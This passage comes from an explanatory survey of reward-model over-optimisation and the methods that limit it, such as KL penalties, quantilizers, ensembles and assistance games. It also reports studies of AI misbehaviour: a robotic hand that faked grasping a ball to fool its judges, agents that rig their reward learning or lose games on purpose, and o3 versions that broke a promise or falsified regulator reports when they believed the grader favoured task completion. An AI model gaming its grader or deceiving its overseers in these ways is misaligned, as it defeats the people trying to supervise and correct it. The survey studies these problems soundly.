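A gold model from a different family, which Aouad and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used, is less likely to share the proxy's mistakes. But Aouad and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's judgements, so the proxies could still learn its biases. A gold model can also err in the other direction and give low scores to unfamiliar answers that people would like.

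Simulated labels are also more regular than human ones. Gao and colleagues' gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, and the noise that Aouad and colleagues added followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whereas people's mistakes follow no such formula. None of these three groups asked people to judge the optimised answers, so their curves can't show where human approval would peak.

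Even human approval can be misleading. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on the judgements of the people who gave that feedback would probably have given it a high score too.

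## How can optimisation against a learned reward be limited?

In most of the experiments above, the gold reward rose before it fell. A developer wants to keep the rise and avoid the fall, but cannot observe the true reward. Some methods keep the policy close to a reference policy, some end training early, and some change the learned reward so that the policy gains less from the reward's errors.

### Penalising KL divergence

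The usual method for language models trains the policy to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

A large λ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small λ allows strong optimisation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the policy that maximises this. Write π₀(z) for the reference policy's probability of giving answer z, π(z) for the new probability and r(z) for the reward. Adding a little probability to answer z changes the objective at the rate

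r(z) − λ ln(π(z)/π₀(z)) − λ

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the policy could improve by moving probability to an answer with a higher rate. So ln(π(z)/π₀(z)) equals r(z)/λ plus a constant, and therefore

π(z) = π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

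Gans gives an example with three answers, whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives 60% weight to the true value and 40% to a spurious feature, which produces rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer therefore scores highest, but the reference policy gives it only 2% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the policy gives the worst answer every time. The formula yields these results for less extreme settings:

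| Setting | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.1 (mild) | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| λ = 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| λ = 0.005 (strong) | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the middling answer with the best one. Once the middling answer is gone, the policy can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing the best answer with the worst, and below a λ of about 0.008 it is worse than the reference. In the table, the proxy reward keeps rising as λ falls, so finding a good λ requires some evidence about the true reward. Fluri and colleagues' negative theorem for KL penalties showed that a low average error in the reward model isn't enough. The amount of comparison data also limits how large a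 divergence is worth allowing.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Even a large KL penalty can fail if the proxy reward is occasionally enormous. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

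One way to construct such a policy is to choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
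|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 always needs a divergence of about 10. With the heavy tail, it needs almost none, because extreme rewards are not rare enough for the penalty to matter. In the second row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its true return hardly changes unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed.

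Kwa and colleagues also proved a favourable result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong condition. Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet extreme proxy scores come almost entirely from these middling answers. However strictly a developer then selects for proxy reward, the true reward ends up only about one standard deviation above average. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at the average itself, but selection favours the top of the middling range.)

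They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 and gain about 0.02 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always give an answer from the top 1 in 600,000 by proxy reward.

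These tests suggest that heavy tails don't explain most over-optimisation in current reward models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and the models were small. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. They expect heavy tails to matter more for other sources of reward, such as trading profits. Capping the reward removes the tail, but a trading agent would then receive the same reward for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

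In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the reward but replace the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence*. KL is the average of the logarithm of the probability ratio. The Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the average first and then the logarithm, which gives very unlikely answers much more weight. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 between the two rows, while the KL divergence shrinks. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of heavy tails, capping the Rényi divergence also caps the gain in reward. This prevents an illusory gain in the proxy reward, but doesn't itself make the answers better. They report that Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL penalties did, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and under attacks that search for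 high-scoring token sequences.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's possible answers by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.01, it gives a typical answer from the 1% with the highest proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Taylor.

The quantilizer gives no answer more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Let c(z) be any harm that answer z does, measured so that it is never negative. Then

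expected harm = sum over z of π(z) × c(z) ≤ sum over z of (π₀(z)/q) × c(z) = (1/q) × the reference policy's expected harm

For q = 0.01 the multiplier is 100, so if 1 in a million of the reference policy's answers is dangerous, at most 1 in 10,000 of the quantilizer's answers is. This bound holds for any proxy, whatever its errors, and the developer doesn't have to know what the harm is.

A KL limit does not offer this protection. The q = 0.01 quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from the reference policy. Another policy with the same divergence could give an answer a quarter of the time that the reference policy gives once in a billion, whereas the quantilizer would give it at most once in 10 million. Best-of-n sampling has the same protection as the quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q, because it can only return one of n answers drawn from the reference policy.

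The bound is useless if the reference policy does harm often enough. Suppose 0.5% of the business plans people write are fraudulent, and all of these are in the top 1% for expected profit. Half the plans from a quantilizer that samples from that top 1% are then fraudulent. In Gans's example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always gives the worst answer, because that answer makes up the entire top 2%. With q = 0.5, it gives the best answer 96% of the time and the worst 4% of the time, so the average true value is 0.88.

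The multiplier can compound over a sequence of actions. If a robot picks each of ten successive actions from the top 1%, the multiplier can reach 100^10. To keep it at 100, the robot has to rank whole sequences of ten actions, which requires predicting or simulating them.

Limiting harm also doesn't ensure improvement. Kwa and colleagues analysed a policy that picks at random among answers above a reward threshold. This is in effect a quantilizer, with q shrinking as the threshold rises. If the learned reward's errors are independent of the true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the policy's average true reward approaches the reference policy's as q approaches zero, because nearly all the selected answers are ordinary ones with huge errors in their learned reward.

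### Penalties on visit counts

Language-model developers usually apply the KL penalty to the probabilities of individual actions. Over many steps, small changes in those probabilities can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* describes a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

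*Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises changes in the visit counts, using the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared). This is the average ratio of the new visit counts to the reference policy's, weighted by the new counts, minus 1. It requires a proxy whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Dividing each gain over the reference policy by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy, the theorem is

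true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The stronger the correlation, the further the policy can safely move. In Gans's example, ρ is 0.88 and the penalty recommended by the theorem is 0.034 × √χ². The best policy under this penalty gives the best answer 95% of the time and the worst answer 5% of the time. Its true value is 0.875, slightly higher than any KL penalty achieves. Its gain is 0.13, compared with the 0.09 the theorem guarantees. Always giving the worst answer would raise the proxy by 0.09 but incur a penalty of 0.24.

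In the experiments, the researchers trained policies on flawed proxies for several simulated tasks. These are the median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
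| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. On glucose control, only the visit-count penalty improved on the reference policy, and it recovered most of the gain available from the true reward. On pandemic restrictions, the visit-count penalty recovered little of that gain, perhaps because the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns.

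The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight for each method they reported, so a developer without that reward should expect worse results. The theorem has a similar problem, since estimating ρ requires a sample of behaviour with trustworthy scores. It also guarantees improvement only when the right-hand side is above zero, which may not be achievable. Visit counts can't be calculated directly in a large environment, so the method needs a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

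For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, training with the χ² penalty raised the gold reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The difference between the two results is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. The choice between the two kinds of penalty should matter more for language models that act over many steps.

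### Stopping early, and varying the rubric

A developer can also score saved versions of the policy with a better judge and keep the one that scores highest. This method, called early stopping, would have avoided the steep fall in the gold score in Yang and colleagues' science run with their largest model. It requires no theory of the reward's errors, but the judge must be better than the proxy and practical to use repeatedly, and faults that the judge also misses will go undetected. The highest of 30 noisy scores is also likely to be too high, so the developer needs new questions to evaluate the chosen version.

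Yang and colleagues proposed *rubric dropout* to slow the decline. At each training step, the system drops a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria and scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the rest. On average, this doesn't change the answers' relative scores. It mainly adds noise to the scores of answers that stand out on a single criterion, so a trick such as adding headings to satisfy "well-organised" no longer raises the score at every step. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't confirmed it. The method takes one line of code and no extra judging.

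For their largest model, the gold scores were:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, and it slowed the later fall without preventing it. On science questions, the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have done better than training with dropout to the end, though a developer can also combine dropout with early stopping. Dropping half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's score on medical questions. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

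Dropout helps less when several criteria reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and the system drops each independently with probability 50%, it drops both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the gold score further. But no choice of criteria helps if the judge scores answers in a certain style too generously on every criterion.

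### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models and optimise their average score. If one of five wrongly scores the chatbot's harmful answer at 1.1 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.22, well below the good answer's score of 1. A more pessimistic version also subtracts a penalty when the models disagree, so that the policy gains little from those answers.

Neither version corrects an error that all the models share. If all five score the harmful answer at 1.1, the average is 1.1 and the disagreement is zero. More generally, if the errors of any two of m models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

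(variance of one model's error) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If reward models have equally variable errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them reduces the variance of the error by 40%, and averaging more can't reduce it by over 50%. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, because their data has the same gaps and the same biased labels. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar answer is good.

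McKinney and colleagues' average of five reward models removed false high scores in their two-room world, where the separate models evidently erred in different places. Ensembles did worse than a single reward model in a larger comparison by Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters and recorded each method's highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy. GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, reached 1.27 with a single reward model. An ensemble average reached 0.94, and subtracting disagreement between the models raised this to 1.00.

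This measure understates the value of ensembles, because much of their purpose is to reduce the decline after the peak. Still, the result shows that caution can have a drawback, because a penalty on disagreement also discourages the policy from giving good but unfamiliar answers.

### Hedging against regret

Wang and colleagues argue that pessimistic methods usually optimise the wrong quantity. A standard robust method considers every reward function within some distance of the learned one and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return. They instead choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over the same reward functions, and measure regret in points of reward rather than on a scale from 0 to 1.

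Suppose the reward model scores three answers at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the developer allows for errors that add up to 2 points:

| Aim | Answer scored 1 | Answer scored 0.9 | Answer scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best worst-case return | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 51.7% | 46.7% | 1.7% |

When a policy is trained to maximise its worst-case return, the worst case is that its most frequent answer is overrated, and the only protection is to spread probability evenly, even onto an answer that looks bad. The worst case for regret is that the policy gives too little probability to the answer that is really the best. The two leading answers are the most likely to be the best, so they get most of the probability. Wang and colleagues proved that if the reward model ranks all answers correctly, the regret method's true return is at least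 as high as the standard method's.

A language model has too many possible answers for this calculation, so the method adds a bonus to the sampled answers' rewards, based on each answer's score and how often the policy gives it. The allowance for error grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. In the benchmark, the standard robust method reached a gold reward of 0.79, while this version reached 1.43, averaged over five runs. This version adds very little computation, but the gold reward can still fall if training goes on too long.

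Wang and colleagues set the initial allowance by comparing the proxy with a gold model on a small set of answers, and they also used a gold model to tune other settings. The method therefore depends on a better score than the proxy's, although it never trains on one. They also trained without an explicit KL penalty, so their results don't show how the method compares with using one, which is common practice. A developer can't choose a huge allowance to be safe, because in the theory the policy then approaches giving every possible answer an equal chance, which for a language model means random text.

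### What must the developer already know?

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A reference policy, and a λ chosen with evidence about the true reward | Improvement only under strong conditions on the errors |
| Quantilizer | A reference policy whose expected harm is tolerable even after multiplying it by 1/q | Expected harm of at most 1/q times the reference policy's |
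| χ² penalty on visit counts | A reference policy under which proxy and true reward correlate, and an estimate of the correlation | A lower limit on the true gain, which may be negative |
| Early stopping | A better score for occasional checks | Nothing beyond what that score measures |
| Ensemble | Reward models that make different mistakes | Nothing against shared mistakes |
| Robust regret | A limit on the total error in the reward | Limited regret, if the error is within the limit |
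| Rubric dropout | Many criteria without a common flaw | None |

The strongest guarantees depend on assumptions about a reference policy. A quantilizer needs a reference policy that rarely does serious harm. A policy that refuses every request meets this condition, but choosing among its answers cannot produce a useful one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, instead assume that the reference policy gives a good answer with probability at least γ. They leave the policy unchanged and select among its answers. Sampling (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) answers is enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, if 10% of answers are good, 47 answers include a good one at least 99% of the time, but the assumption allows the other 90% to be dangerous. They also characterise the sets of possible rewards for which a system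 can learn from data to pick out the good answer.

A useful reference policy has to meet both conditions, and developers can usually get one only where people already do the task well enough for a model to imitate them. Christiano and colleagues had no such policy for their simulated backflip, where training began with random movements. Even the best 1% of random movements don't include a backflip, and a q small enough to include one would make the multiplier 1/q too large to give any protection. Limits that depend on a reference policy are therefore weakest on tasks that nobody can demonstrate, which are the tasks where a learned reward is most useful.

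## What does it mean to use a learned reward as an input?

All the methods above train or select for a high learned reward, within some limit. Skalse and colleagues' advice to treat reward learning as a means allows a larger change, where the learned reward no longer defines the goal. Researchers have instead treated it as evidence about what people want, as a signal that shapes a policy during training, and as a tool for ranking or inspecting behaviour. Most of these proposals still maximise something, and their safety depends on what they maximise.

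### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target and staying off the grass. When the robot is in use, it comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive into it.

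They propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants, made with a particular environment in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly like in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return, in training, of the behaviour the stated reward produces)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a posterior, which is its updated belief about the true reward:

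P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is the prior, the robot's belief before it saw Alice's reward. Suppose she could have written one of two rewards, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. The route she prefers is worth 2 points to her and the other 0. If β is 1 and she prefers dirt, she writes the reward that favours dirt with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If she prefers grass, she writes it with probability 12%. A robot that starts with even odds and then sees the reward that favours dirt becomes 88% sure that she prefers dirt.

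Alice's choice between the two rewards leaves the robot's prior belief about lava unchanged. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so her probability of choosing each reward does not depend on whether lava is worth −10, 0 or 10 points to her.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still drive into the lava. Suppose it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and crossing saves 2 points compared with going round. On average lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives in, as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample a set of rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best result under the worst of them. In the worst case, crossing is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so the robot goes round.

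The worst case depends on where each candidate reward sets zero. Adding a different constant to each candidate doesn't change how it ranks routes of the same length, but it can change which route has the best worst case. The example sets the detour's reward to zero under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results in their experiments by setting the reward for typical behaviour in the training environment to zero.

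The tests used small grid worlds that had no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than the literal one. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but afterwards one of them mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, with no label for lava. The method still helped, but it worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

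A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to need to ask the designer about new situations. They also note that the method can't work well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or something close to it. If the robot considers only the values 0 and 10 for lava, it will favour driving in even when it plans for the worst case. Their simple model of Alice's mistakes also doesn't allow for systematic bias. The robot still maximises a reward, but it is now the worst-case value under the robot's own beliefs, so the main danger becomes errors in those beliefs rather than errors in the stated reward.

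### Assistance games

An *assistance game* extends this idea from a single written reward to everything a person does. Several of the same researchers introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. The robot maximises the expected value of that reward and learns about it from the person's actions.

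This gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 5 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Carrying out the plan is worth 1 point on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Showing the plan to someone who always judges it correctly is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 points on average, because that person will stop the plan if it is bad.

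But whether the robot asks depends on its assumptions. If it assigns probability e to the person misjudging a plan, asking is worth 3 − 5e, which is no better than going ahead once e reaches 40%. A robot that overestimates how often people make mistakes will therefore override people who are right. A robot whose prior rules out a bad plan will also go ahead without asking. Observing people for longer may not correct either error, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes.

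### Can an agent steer what it learns?

An agent that acts while it is still learning its reward may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this using the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points if "banker" is the right answer, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 point if "doctor" is the right answer. The child adopts whichever answer it hears first.

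They define two conditions that a learning process might meet. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward, so that the agent can only discover it:

P(reward | history) = sum over environments of P(reward | environment) × P(environment | history)

where a history is the full record of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent ends up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

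If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent answers independently and both answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents disagree, its choice still decides its career. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can get the answer it wants by choosing whom to ask.

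Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on this problem in a small grid world, where the agent loses 0.1 points per move and the father is closer than the mother. They defined the mother's answer as correct. An agent that asks nobody stays undecided and gives each career half the weight.

| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | True reward | True reward with the remedy below |
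|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer, either one equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |

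In the last row, the agent expects 4.9 points by its own estimate. It does better by not learning, because half of 10 is far more than the 1 point it could earn as a doctor.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward it might have. Suppose the parents disagree as in the third row, and asking the mother lowers the score by one point whichever career is right. An agent that maximises only the final score still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that agents never make this kind of choice if the process is unriggable, and that every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of its rewards.

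An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to earning the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for White's victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

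One remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's influence. For example, an agent might have to maximise the reward that a person would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note isn't evidence of what the person would have written. In the grid world, the reward is set by the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding her or asking someone else.

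This works only if designers can specify in advance what counts as asking and who should be asked. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Marklund and colleagues expected a proxy to do better if the designer kept correcting it than if it were fixed at the start, but those corrections give a capable agent something to manipulate.

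The incentive arises because the agent's objective covers both learning the reward and acting on it. Christiano and colleagues alternated between the two, and in each round of training they scored the policy only with the current reward model. This doesn't directly favour behaviour that changes later reward models, but it can still favour behaviour that misleads the judges, as when the robotic hand only seemed to grasp the ball.

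### Does training on a reward produce a policy that seeks it?

Unlike the agent discussed so far, a trained policy needn't have a reward, or beliefs about one, that it plans to maximise. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that in policy gradient training a reward only strengthens whatever in the network led to it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and reach for it. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself. But training has never strengthened any computation about getting reward, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would press it. A robot that wants rubbish in bins also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to want something else. Turner counts a policy as a reward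 optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can have only one of them.

The usual objection is that training selects policies with high reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about that. Training also selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward, so if the goal in every training environment is the only red object, training favours going to red objects as much as seeking reward. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and instead think about which computations a reward will strengthen.

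Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on comparisons, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He thought a policy would learn to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that a system trained on human feedback can almost always score slightly better by working out what people will rate highly. Steve Byrnes answered that training doesn't always produce the policy with the slightly higher reward, since other features of training, such as regularisation, can favour a different one.

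Another reason to expect reward-seeking, given in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The same reason makes several related goals plausible, so it doesn't favor reward over them.

Turner later limited his claim to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. One answer on the discussion page *When is reward ever the optimization target* accepts the claim for some systems, but argues that highly capable agents will plan with a world model and will maximise reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Turner also said that he hadn't analysed language models that undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining. He acknowledged that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they help with every task, while skill at tidying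 helps with only one. Current language models fit both descriptions, since they are pretrained on text that includes a great deal about how developers train and grade models, and are then trained on many kinds of task.

### What models learn from graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether such models seek reward. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developer, so the researchers had to set the grader against the developer to tell the models apart.

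They did this by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and choose the answer it expected the testers to want.

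In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning and without safety training. This is how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
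|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Most of the difference therefore came from the model becoming honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On 14 sets of tasks, they made the grader's preference conflict with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, and measured which one the model followed. They compared rates by the difference in their log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On the promise test, that difference is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over all tasks, the model increasingly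 followed the grader as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

They then looked at models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. So models that had learned to cheat on some tasks also adapted more to the grader's supposed preferences in harmless matters of style.

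Other studies they cite fit these results. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding open cheating during training made models misbehave more in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, narrows the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward, which gives the model less reason to treat the two as separate aims. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 represents environments where cheating is easy differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

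To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify which was which. It mostly succeeded, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. The method itself might also be biased towards the grader, in which case changes between versions of one model are better evidence than the size of any single gap. The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't show how the released model behaves.

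These results are stronger evidence against Turner's prediction than against his account of how training works. If a pretrained model already thinks about graders, and those thoughts help it score well, training will strengthen them just as it strengthens thoughts about rubbish. That would explain why the late version of o3 is more sensitive to the grader than the early one. But the experiments don't show that o3 values reward for its own sake, because the definition also covers a model that pleases its grader for some other purpose.

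The training algorithm still maximises the learned reward in either case. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured can occur even if the policy doesn't want reward, because training moves it towards high-scoring answers whatever it is pursuing. So Turner's argument is no reason for developers to stop worrying about errors in the reward.

Inspecting the reward doesn't replace testing the policy trained on it. Leike and colleagues counted it as an advantage that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the system is optimising for, but this is true of the training algorithm and not necessarily of the trained policy. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Anyone who had inspected that reward would have found nothing wrong with it. Even a reward for honesty could have made the late version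 of o3 honest only while it expected the grader to reward honesty.

### Rewards for ranking answers

A learned reward can be useful without training anything, for example to choose among answers that a model has already written. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a reward for this purpose that people can read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: its length, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, and the share of the text on each of five topics. It then trains a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is a demonstration:

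reward = log P(demonstration | the eight features)

The classifier gives a weight to each feature, its square and its product with every other feature, so a developer can see what raises the score. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 produced the demonstrations, writing separate answers for adults and children.

Wiliński and colleagues first used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers from a 20-billion-parameter model. Another language model judged the chosen answer better than a random one in 58% of the cases where its judgments were consistent. The classifier was much better at telling demonstrations from the model's answers, but that is easier than ranking 16 similar answers from the same model. Picking the best answer still maximises the learned reward, but only over 16 candidates, which limits the effect of errors in the reward.

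They also trained two small models on the reward. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to the original. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step, trains a model to imitate the demonstrations directly.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED reward only | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED reward | 85.8% | 61.8% |
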